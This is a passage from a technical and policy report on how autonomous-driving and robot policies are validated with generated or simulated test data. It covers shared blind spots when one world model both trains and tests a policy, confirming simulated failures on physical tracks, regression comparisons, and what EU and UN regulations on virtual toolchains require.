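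A team working on autonomous driving would find 3S hard to copy, because a few hundred held-out recordings are too few to train a video generator from scratch. Adapting a large existing generator could bring back the errors that its training footage shares with the policy's training footage.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, derive mathematical limits on the real error. They divide the possible cases into regions, each centred on one real labelled example. Let $F_{\text{gen}}$ be the model's error on generated data, $p_i$ the real share of region $i$, and $d_i$ the average difference in loss between generated and real cases there. With unlimited data, the real error satisfies

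$$F_{\text{real}} \ge F_{\text{gen}} - \sum_i p_i d_i.$$

OSYN generates many cases and keeps those that make a finite-sample version of this lower limit as high as possible. In the reported experiments, its estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods on simulated and tabular data. But OSYN requires the real-world share of cases in each region, which it estimates from the generator. If the generator leaves out a condition, the omission also distorts the calculation meant to assess the generator's data.

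The wheelchair detector misses 5% of generated cases and 60% of real ones, so the average difference in loss is 0.59 if generated and real cases are paired at random. The formula then gives a lower limit of 5% minus 59%, which is below zero and so provides no information. Calculating the 59% also requires data from real wheelchair users at dusk. The lower limit can show that a system is too dangerous to release if it is high enough, but it can't show that a system is safe.

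## Using generated tests to find failures and compare versions

A generated test can be useful even when nobody knows how closely its score matches real-world performance. If a policy drives into a wheelchair user in a generated scene, engineers can stage the same crossing with a dummy on a test track. If the car doesn't stop there either, the fault is real, whether or not the policy trained on the generator that made the scene.

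A pass is much less informative than a failure. It shows that the policy handled one scene as the generator produced it, but it isn't evidence about scenes the generator can't produce. When training and testing share a generator, a search can miss failures, though any failure that is confirmed is still real.

### From a generated failure to a confirmed one

Most generated scenes are easy, so a tester needs a way to look for hard ones. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce potential failures from any starting arrangement of traffic at a four-way intersection. *StressDream* (2026) instead steers an existing video world model towards plausible failures described in text, which ordinary generation from the same recent frames and actions often misses. Because these methods target failures,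 the share of runs that fail does not estimate how often the policy would fail on the road.

Next, the tester screens out impossible scenes and failures that the simulator caused. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits tasks in which robots place objects in thin-walled containers. Most failures of two policies on these tasks involved a false contact caused by a setting in the collision software. Fixing the setting raised one policy's successes from 89 to 98 in 100 runs, and the other's from 269 to 290 in 300.

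Another way to screen is to run each scene in several simulators and keep the failures that occur in all of them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) did this with lane-keeping software in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*. When they searched with one simulator, 47% of the failures recurred across simulators, compared with 70% when they searched with several. They call these failures "valid", but this only means that the simulators agree. Simulators can share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's programs did, and the screen would discard a real failure that only one of them exposes.

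Automatic screens also make mistakes. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), software checked whether an edited driving image still showed the same road. Of the 87 edits on which human reviewers reached a clear verdict, the software had accepted 51, 3 of them wrongly, and rejected 36, 16 of them wrongly. A tester should therefore record how many failures the screen removes and have people review a random sample of them.

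The tester then randomly samples the remaining failures and tries to reproduce each one on a track or looks for a matching event in real driving logs. Suppose 2,000 failures remain, and the tester reproduces 40 out of a sample of 100. That is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 50%, so roughly 620 to 1,000 of the 2,000 are reproducible. The number of real failures the search missed remains unknown.

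The sample has to be random, because engineers who pick the most convincing videos will probably reproduce a higher share of the failures. They should also set the number of attempts in advance. If the real car fails in three attempts out of ten, a single attempt will miss the fault 70% of the time, and three attempts will all miss it 34% of the time, so a failure that nobody reproduces may still be real. Grouping the failures by cause before sampling also helps, since one fault may account for most of the 2,000.

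For dangerous manoeuvres, simulation can help choose where to start real trials. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. The real trials took place at only about 6 metres per second, in a region where the simulation predicted that the car could complete the turn. The car rotated as it had in simulation, but comparing the real trials with 98 simulated runs exposed a defect that neither set of data revealed alone.

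### How often simulated failures turn out to be real

Few studies compare simulated test results with physical ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and warns that using real-world content in a simulator doesn't establish that simulated and physical tests have the same outcome. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robotics researchers rarely measure whether a system that passes in simulation also passes on the physical robot.

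In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) searched for patches of noise that, when added to a small wheeled robot's camera image, made the robot leave its track. They ran 60 of these tests twice each in a conventional simulator and compared the results with the physical robot's.

| | Failed in reality | Passed in reality | Share that failed in reality |
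|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Passed in simulation | 28 | 31 | 47% |

When the robot failed a test in simulation, it also failed on the physical track 95% of the time, but it still failed there in nearly half of the tests it had passed in simulation. The 95% partly reflects a high overall failure rate, since the robot failed on the physical track in 72% of all comparisons. The physical track also had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the failures that the simulator missed.

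A simulator can also produce failures that don't occur in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) tested a small vehicle driving around obstacles in matched simulated and real scenes. It also tested the vehicle in mixed reality, where the physical vehicle drives while software inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. The table shows the three cases in which the simulated and real results differed.

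| Driving system and scene | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the lidar case, the real vehicle completed all eight runs once the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, so the failures came from perception. Mixed reality gave the right count in all three cases, though the samples are small. It could be a safe way to reproduce generated failures that involve people, but a virtual wheelchair copied from the generator would include the generator's errors.

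For learned generators, the published evidence consists mostly of examples. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics team searched for unsafe behaviour by editing hazards into images of a robot's workspace. In one generated run, the gripper touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, but doesn't report how many scenes it tried to reproduce, so readers can't calculate what share of these attempts succeeded. A Gemini model also filtered the test scenarios, and it might have left out hazards that the policy overlooks too, since both come from the same model family.

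Some studies rely on engineers' opinions instead. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes 429 generated tests, in which one navigation system succeeded only 40.3% of the time. Engineers recognised the failures from real robots, and all eight participants rated the method effective at finding unknown failures. A failure that engineers recognise is worth investigating, but relying on recognition favours the kinds of failure that people have already seen.

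### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of a failure, an engineer can make a controlled edit, which changes only one thing, such as the weather, a pedestrian's clothing or a car's position. The VALERIE system from Intel Labs does this with street scenes built from 3D models. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) proposes rendering a scene again at another time of day when a detector misses a pedestrian in it. If the detector then finds the pedestrian, the lighting contributed to the miss.

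Hagn also placed different objects in front of the same pedestrian and tested two models trained on another synthetic dataset, SynPeDS. Both missed the pedestrian's outstretched arms, and one labelled the road under the pedestrian as pavement. The SynPeDS training data contained no such pose, and its pedestrians stood on pavements. Adding test images with the same gaps would not have exposed either error.

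In another experiment, Hagn looked for pedestrians that detectors missed even though their size, contrast and visibility suggested they should have been found. A detector trained on the European dataset CityPersons missed 23 such pedestrians, and one trained on EuroCity Persons missed 15. These included one in traditional Arab clothing and several who were sitting or kneeling. All of them were computer-generated, so a tester would still need real photographs to confirm the weakness.

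*Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) applies the same idea to drone detection, testing detectors on the same synthetic scenes in clear and bad weather. Every kind of bad weather reduced performance on average, and because only the weather's appearance changed, the drop could be attributed to it.

Edits by a learned generator are harder to control because the generator redraws the image. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) shows weather edits that added invented content, which the researchers had to correct. The Gemini Robotics team edited only the robot's overhead view, and a second model then generated the other three camera views to match. A driving generator prompted to add snow might also remove pedestrians if the snowy streets in its training data had fewer of them.

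A tester can estimate these side effects by running an edit that asks for no change. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians in the original noon scenes and 9% after an edit to dusk. If it also misses 7% after the generator redraws the scenes at noon, the redrawing accounts for three of the five extra percentage points, and dusk adds about two. This test doesn't catch unintended changes that the generator makes only when it edits a scene to dusk, so people should also compare a sample of the edited images with the originals.

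An edit can also change what the car should do. The researchers who used diffusion edits for lane-keeping tests left out conditions such as snow, because a car may have to steer differently on a slippery road. Moving the car raises a similar problem, because a recording can't confirm how other drivers would have reacted. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) lists several world models, including Waymo's, that their developers present as able to show what would have happened if a car had driven differently.

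### Comparing software versions

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. A generator can give the old and new versions of a driving system the same starting scenes, for example 10,000 of them, so that some of the generator's errors affect both versions equally.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,700 | 40 |
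| Old version fails | 110 | 150 |

The number of failures falls from 260 to 190, with 110 scenes changing from fail to pass and 40 from pass to fail. If the update had made no difference, these 150 changes would have split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance. Engineers should still examine the 40 new failures before release, because the lower total doesn't show them.

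Some test results change between runs of the same software. Sohail and colleagues ran 60 tests twice each and got 61 failures. Because that total is odd, at least one test must have failed once and passed once. The tester should therefore run the old version twice. If about 40 of its passes turn into failures on the second run, the 40 new failures seen after the update are no evidence that it broke anything.

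When testers compare two versions of a policy, everything else in the test has to stay the same. The collision repair described earlier raised one robot policy's success rate by seven points without any change to the policy. A team that made the repair and updated the policy at the same time could mistake that gain for an improvement in the policy. Testers also need to use the version that will run in the vehicle. According to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, a model may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's computer, so they test it again in simulation.

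The comparison becomes unfair if only the new version has trained on the generator's output.

### Testing a repair

Circular validation often happens on a small scale when a team repairs a failure. Suppose a policy fails 30% of generated wheelchair crossings. The team generates 5,000 more, trains the policy on them, and finds that it fails only 2% of a fresh batch from the same generator. The policy may have learned to give way to wheelchair users, or only to recognise how this generator draws them.

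A control experiment can help estimate how much of the improvement comes from general familiarity with the generator. The team trains another copy of the old policy on 5,000 ordinary scenes from the same generator. If that copy fails 20% of the wheelchair crossings, general familiarity may account for 10 of the 28 points of improvement. The other 18 could still come from familiarity with how the generator draws wheelchairs, so the repair also needs a real-world test.

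A team with 40 confirmed failures can give 20 to the engineers and keep 20 to test the repair on the track. If the new version passes all 20, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 14% of similar cases, provided the 20 are independent and randomly sampled.

The team should rerun the old version on the same tests as the new one, because comparing new results with a list of past failures exaggerates improvement. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of failing each of 10,000 scenes, and it fails 100. If the team reruns only those 100 scenes with the same policy, the policy will fail about one of them, so a repair that did nothing would appear to have fixed about 99% of the failures.

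### How realistic a test has to be

Images that cause more failures aren't necessarily a better test. Of the three methods in the diffusion-editing study, the one that people rated least realistic found the most failures. In the least familiar conditions, it caused one lane-keeping model to leave the lane or crash 74 times, compared with 10 times for a more realistic method. The model may have failed more often only because the images looked strange.

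A dataset that is useful for training may not be useful for testing. In *VALERIE22*, Grau and Hagn (2023) trained a model on their synthetic dataset and tested it on real images. On three of five real datasets, it did better than models trained on three other synthetic datasets. This is good evidence that a model can learn about real streets from VALERIE22, but the experiment didn't measure whether the dataset makes a model fail where it would fail in reality, as a test set must.

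VALERIE22 also records each object's distance and how much of each person is hidden, so a tester can look for missing conditions. Hagn summarised the size, position, visibility and contrast of pedestrians in VALERIE and in a real dataset, then drew a boundary around the synthetic ones. As the synthetic data grew, the number of real pedestrians outside the boundary fell from 40 to 28 and then 19. With the largest synthetic dataset, the number ranged from 3 for the loosest boundary to 302 for the tightest. The summary didn't include clothing or wheelchairs, so these figures don't cover them.

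*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) proposes judging realism by its effect on safety. A badly drawn pedestrian 200 metres from a slow car doesn't matter, but if the detector would miss a real pedestrian just ahead, it should miss the generated one too. The paper argues that passing tests on suitable synthetic data can then provide a "strong safety guarantee" for real behaviour.

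Their definition is too weak to support that claim. Let $d$ describe a scene, $W(d)$ be all real images that match the description, and $f$ be the detector. A generated image $x$ has safety-aware fidelity if

$$\exists\, x' \in W(d):\; f(x) \equiv_s f(x'),$$

where $\equiv_s$ means that the two outputs agree on everything relevant to safety. One matching real image is enough. The wheelchair detector from the worked example finds 40% of real wheelchair users at dusk, so a generated image in which it succeeds can meet the definition by matching one of those successes. The detector still misses the other 60%.

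A guarantee would require the outputs to agree for every real image in $W(d)$ and the test to include every description the car might encounter. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they made the definition one-sided for simplicity and only assume their results will carry over to new scenes.

Their experiment also leaves many mismatches. They made synthetic versions of 90 real driving photographs and counted the nearby objects that a detector found in one image of a pair but not the other. They then tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness. For one detector on images restyled to resemble CARLA, the best combination left 105 mismatches and the worst left 123. Because they chose the best combination on the same 90 pairs, it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. A second detector had at least 215 mismatches on the same images. A team that replaces its detector therefore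 needs to compare the generated images with real ones again, even if the generator hasn't changed.

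## What regulations and standards require of virtual tests

A company that wants approval for a driverless vehicle has to convince an authority that its simulated tests are sound. Regulators assess the whole toolchain, meaning all the models and software used for virtual testing. The main European rules on toolchains don't forbid a company to test a policy in the world model that trained it, or explicitly require the company to disclose this. Some clauses could still expose the overlap, depending on what the assessor asks for.

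### Which texts are in force

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* is binding law throughout the European Union. It governs type approval, in which an authority examines a type of vehicle before it goes on the market. It covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, and vehicles that park themselves. Part 4 of its Annex III explains how to assess a toolchain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for self-parking vehicles, and left Part 4 unchanged.

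UN Regulation 185 covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the text at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement, which have until 30 January 2027 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and will enter into force on the date of adoption. It was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026. Even after adoption, it won't apply in a country that has objected or has given notice that it won't apply the regulation from that date.

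Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is a parallel text under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. A global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin incorporating all or part of it into national rules, or to explain in writing why it can't. According to UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), China told the working party on automated vehicles that its own regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

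Both UN texts will share a guidance document, which is still a draft. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent a revised version to the World Forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. The guidance explains the requirements and suggests suitable evidence, but UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) states that it adds no obligations.

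### Records the EU regulation requires

Under Part 4, the manufacturer must write a "simulation handbook" and keep it up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. It must store every version of the toolchain that produced data for certification and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. If a model has random elements, the manufacturer must measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. With a learned world model, this means keeping the random seed and the number of sampling steps along with the checkpoint.

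The manufacturer must also document the data used to validate the toolchain and the procedure used to calibrate the models. The rules define a model parameter as a value that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from real-world data. A world model's weights fit that definition, so a strict assessor could treat its training as calibration and require a list of the driving logs it was trained on.

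These records describe the test generator, and Part 4 doesn't require equivalent records for the policy's training data. Part 2 of the same annex does require the manufacturer to identify the methods and tools it used to design the driving software, which should include the name of any world model used to train the policy. The assessor may then have the names of both generators, in separate documents, but no clause requires anyone to compare them.

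If a supplier built the world model, the manufacturer has to explain why it trusts the "quality and integrity" of what the supplier provided. The explanation could cover the generator's parent model and training data, but the clause doesn't specify either. It could instead consist of a quality certificate and a description of the supplier's internal checks, which would leave most of the provenance audit undone.

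### Comparison with reality

The manufacturer must compare the toolchain with the real world, using measures such as detection rate, speed, time to collision or when braking begins. It must also justify how large a difference it will accept for the purpose of the test. Part 4 doesn't set a numerical limit or prescribe a measure, so a company could propose a correlation across policies. Correlation can't reveal a constant error, so an assessor should also ask for the average difference.

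Which policy drives in the comparison matters more for circular validation. Part 4 doesn't require this to be the policy submitted for approval, even though some of the suggested measures, such as when braking begins, depend on the policy. The manufacturer may validate models of the sensors, surroundings and vehicle separately or in combination, but even the most complete combination listed doesn't include the driving software.

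The manufacturer may also reuse results from an earlier credibility assessment. This is reasonable for a model of tyre friction, which doesn't become less accurate when the driving software changes. But inflation in a learned world model can change with the policy, so even a correct comparison made with last year's policy may be no use for estimating this year's inflation.

### Uncertainty and different modelling approaches

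Part 4 requires the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the input data, the model's parameters and the model's structure. The manufacturer must then work out how these uncertainties affect the test results and add a safety margin where necessary. It should also separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Running a world model with more random seeds measures only uncertainty due to chance, so it would not measure an error due to lack of knowledge, such as wheelchairs that move like walking adults.

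For uncertainty from the model's structure, the regulation suggests "comparing the output of different modelling approaches whenever possible". This is the regulation's closest equivalent to a cross-generator test. Suppose a policy succeeds in 98% of runs in a learned world model and 91% in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. At least one of the two scores is probably wrong by several points, and the manufacturer would have to account for this in its safety margin.

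The clause doesn't define what counts as a different approach, so a company might compare two world models derived from the same parent model, such as BirdDreams and OmniDreams, which could agree because they inherited the same errors. A company could also argue that no second simulator was available, since the clause applies only "whenever possible". An assessor can address both problems by asking what the two models have in common and requesting a simulator built with another method.

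A less obvious clause requires the manufacturer to consider the possible harm to people and "the degree to which the simulated results" influence the driving system when judging whether a tool is critical enough to need a full credibility assessment. A world model that only tests a policy influences it indirectly, through the engineers' decisions, while one that also trains the policy helps to determine how it drives. The clause therefore gives an assessor good grounds to ask whether the toolchain supplied training data. But it only determines how thoroughly to examine the tool, and the examination includes no test for shared errors.

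### Physical tests under the EU regulation

The regulation doesn't allow approval based on simulation alone. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that suit the vehicle's intended operating conditions. The set includes stationary and crossing pedestrians, cyclists, blocked lanes and temporary roadworks. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout, and it can require further scenarios. Separately, Part 4 allows the authority to run physical tests to check the toolchain.

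These powers are the regulation's strongest protection against circular validation, because a track test doesn't depend on the generator. However, the listed collision tests don't include a wheelchair user. For conditions the authority doesn't test, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety by other means, which may include the toolchain. If the generator and the authority's list omit the same condition, the vehicle can pass every test.

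### What the UN texts add

Regulation 185 and GTR 26 depend heavily on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining that the texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

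Foretellix, which sells validation software, quotes the regulation's main clauses on coverage on its page *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. Under paragraph 7.3.2.16(a), the manufacturer must explain how its scenarios cover the intended operating conditions and what metrics and targets it used. Under 8.3.2.1.2, the assessor checks whether the "combined coverage" of virtual, track and real-world tests is sufficient. Paragraph 8.3.2.4.1.5 requires the tests to be suitable in terms of "coverage, consistency, and relevance".

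Coverage mainly concerns which situations a test includes, so it does more to check the mix of situations in a generated test than whether they are depicted accurately. Ten thousand generated wheelchair crossings could count towards coverage even if every wheelchair moves incorrectly. Combining the three kinds of test can make this worse, because a company with no real recordings of wheelchair users at dusk could use generated ones instead, and a shared blind spot is most likely in situations like these. The consistency requirement gives an assessor a reason to compare virtual and physical results, but only for situations tested both ways. None of the clauses Foretellix quotes requires training and test data to come from separate sources.

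UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would add a paragraph to the global text requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A company that knows its world model was trained on little snow would have to disclose this. The requirement is less useful for shared blind spots, because the company usually doesn't know about them.

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests under paragraph 8.3.3.1 of Regulation 185. In April 2026, SAE and the European Commission each proposed guidance on this paragraph. SAE's *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026) would let the assessor request evidence from additional scenarios, and describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests. The Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would allow confirmatory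 tests to be virtual, if they stay within what the toolchain can do. The choice of test matters because rerunning the manufacturer's tests in its own world model should produce nearly the same score. That would confirm that the company reported its results honestly, but the new score would be as inflated as the original.

### Standards for test environments and AI

ISO, the international standards organisation, has guidelines for qualifying virtual test environments. They apply to open-loop and closed-loop tests, from software-only simulation to setups that include a real vehicle. They don't cover validating individual simulation models, such as sensor models, or evaluating the driving system itself.

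Both exclusions matter for circular validation. In a conventional simulator, the sensor model is a separate component that can be validated under another standard. A learned world model may produce the traffic, lighting and camera image in one network, with no clear boundary between the environment and the sensor model. Circular validation also depends on both the policy and the test, so qualifying the environment alone cannot rule it out.

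The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which leave a person responsible for the vehicle, also has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

Developers may also cite ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, or UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products. If a developer claims independent test data under either standard, an assessor should check whether "independent" means different records or different sources. A rule against reusing records would not prevent circular validation, because new video from the same generator repeats the generator's errors.

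### An imagined submission

Suppose a company applies for EU approval of a driverless shuttle. The company trained the shuttle's driving policy in a world model called A, then tested the policy in the same checkpoint of A, where it passed 99.5% of 200,000 runs. On real streets, the policy would fail 60% of encounters with wheelchair users crossing at dusk, compared with 5% in A.

The handbook contains a comparison of A with the track on 60 track scenarios. An earlier policy, trained on recordings, passed 55 of them in A and 54 on the track. The difference of 1.7 percentage points is within the company's tolerance of 5. The company also ran the new policy in a second world model, B, and got almost the same score as in A. The handbook doesn't mention that B descends from the same parent model as A.

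The table applies the main clauses to this submission. The last three rows assume that Regulation 185 is in force and that the company applies under it too.

| Clause | What it requires or allows | Would it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Annex III, Part 2, 3.5.2 | Company identifies its design tools | Partly: it should name A as a training tool |
| Part 4, 3.2.3.1 and 3.2.6.2 | Company traces results to toolchain versions | Partly: it names A as the test tool |
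| Part 4, 3.2.5.2 | Company documents validation data and calibration | No: the policy's training data are outside its scope |
| Part 4, 3.2.4.5 | Company justifies its trust in outside inputs | Only if the assessor asks about A's and B's origins |
| Part 4, 3.3.3.3 | Company justifies its tolerance for differences from reality | No: the comparison used an earlier policy |
| Part 4, 3.3.5.2 | Company considers how far simulation influences the driving system | Possibly: A trained the policy |
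| Part 4, 3.4.5.9.4 | Company compares modelling approaches where possible | No: A and B have inherited the same errors |
| Part 3, point 8 | Authority conducts or witnesses a minimum set of tests | Only if it adds a wheelchair user |
| Part 4, 3.4.5.8.1 and 4.5 | Authority may run physical tests of the toolchain | Yes, if they include a wheelchair user at dusk |
| Part 5, 2.3 | Company reports each year on performance in use | Possibly, but only after release |
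| UN Regulation 185, 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessor checks combined coverage | No: the generated crossings count towards coverage |
| UN Regulation 185, 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessor checks coverage, consistency and relevance | Only if there are matching real tests |
| UN Regulation 185, 8.3.3.1 | Assessor may run confirmatory tests | Only if they don't rely on A or a related model |

An assessor who compares the first two rows will see that A was used for both training and testing. This overlap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which conditions A depicts wrongly. If the company repeated the 60 track scenarios with the new policy, the results would help measure inflation in those scenarios, but they would not expose the wheelchair problem unless at least one scenario includes a wheelchair user.

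A staged crossing at dusk would expose it quickly. With a 60% failure rate, the policy has a 94% chance of failing at least one of three independent attempts. The assessor can also compare the results with the handbook. At the 5% failure rate measured in A, the policy would fail three attempts out of five only about 0.1% of the time, so if it does, the generated score for that slice is almost certainly wrong. Five runs on a track can therefore be enough to overturn a result from thousands of generated ones, but only if someone thinks to include wheelchairs in the track test.

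If nobody catches the problem before release, it may emerge in service. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to report safety-critical events without delay and to provide evidence each year that performance on the road is consistent with the pre-release assessment. These reports don't depend on the generator, but a person in a wheelchair may be hurt before the manufacturer has anything to report.

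### The case for general rules

The main argument for leaving the rules general is that simulators differ too much for one set of technical instructions. Part 4 gives this as a reason for a broad framework based on risk. A rule about checkpoints and parent models would be irrelevant to a vehicle-dynamics model, and developers may soon build generators in ways the rule doesn't anticipate. In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators also supported the global text's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA (2026)).

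A ban on using the same generator for training and testing would also be too broad, because it would rule out accurate generators and those whose inflation of test scores a company has corrected with paired tests. If the law required two separate generators, a company could comply without removing the shared errors by buying a second one that learned from the same public video.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed a middle course in an October 2026 presentation, in which manufacturers would set up an AI management system covering data, model development, validation and changes to models. Authorities would regulate the company's processes without requiring a special test for each AI product or a new approval for each model update. The management system could record which generator supplied which data. Without new approvals, however, it would be more important for the company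 to repeat its real-world comparisons after each update.

### The case for an explicit independence requirement

The imagined company could meet all the documentation requirements in Part 4 and still submit an inflated score. Whether the authority finds out depends on one assessor's knowledge of generative models. The EU regulation describes the review of the company's safety argument as a series of spot checks, and an assessor may have no reason to examine the policy's training data. Two equally competent authorities could therefore reach different decisions on the same vehicle.

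If one company supplies the driving policy and another the simulator, the vehicle manufacturer may not know that both started from the same model. A British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs considers approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, and mentions withheld information as a possible difficulty. A legal duty to disclose shared models would give the manufacturer a reason to require this information in its supplier contracts.

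Guidance from the University of York states that simulation can help show how a system handles known triggering conditions, but is less suited to arguing that the system can cope with unknown ones. It concludes that some vehicle-based tests will always be necessary. Shared blind spots strengthen this argument because virtual tests can't reveal them.

The best independence requirement would demand disclosure and real-world evidence instead of banning shared generators. A manufacturer would declare every model, set of driving logs, labeller and judge that contributed to both training and virtual testing. For each safety-relevant slice where the virtual evidence depends on a shared source, it would provide real-world results from the submitted version of the policy. Without these results, it could not count the generated tests as independent evidence of safety in that slice. A manufacturer with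 separate sources would have to do little more than document them.

This would not catch everything, because a company can't declare a common source it doesn't know about, and people would still have to choose the slices. But it would make comparing the training and test generators a standard part of the assessment.

EU assessors can already ask for much of this information under the clauses on design tools, outside inputs and the influence of simulation. The UN guidance document could recommend the declaration as useful evidence, but guidance can't create obligations, so a binding duty would require an amendment. The group responsible for amendments is due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026 in The Hague. Its proposed mandate requires new rules to be "performance based and technology neutral". A duty to disclose shared sources could meet that requirement because it would apply to any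 kind of simulator. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end driving systems, because their decisions are opaque and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. Draft amendments are due by January 2029.
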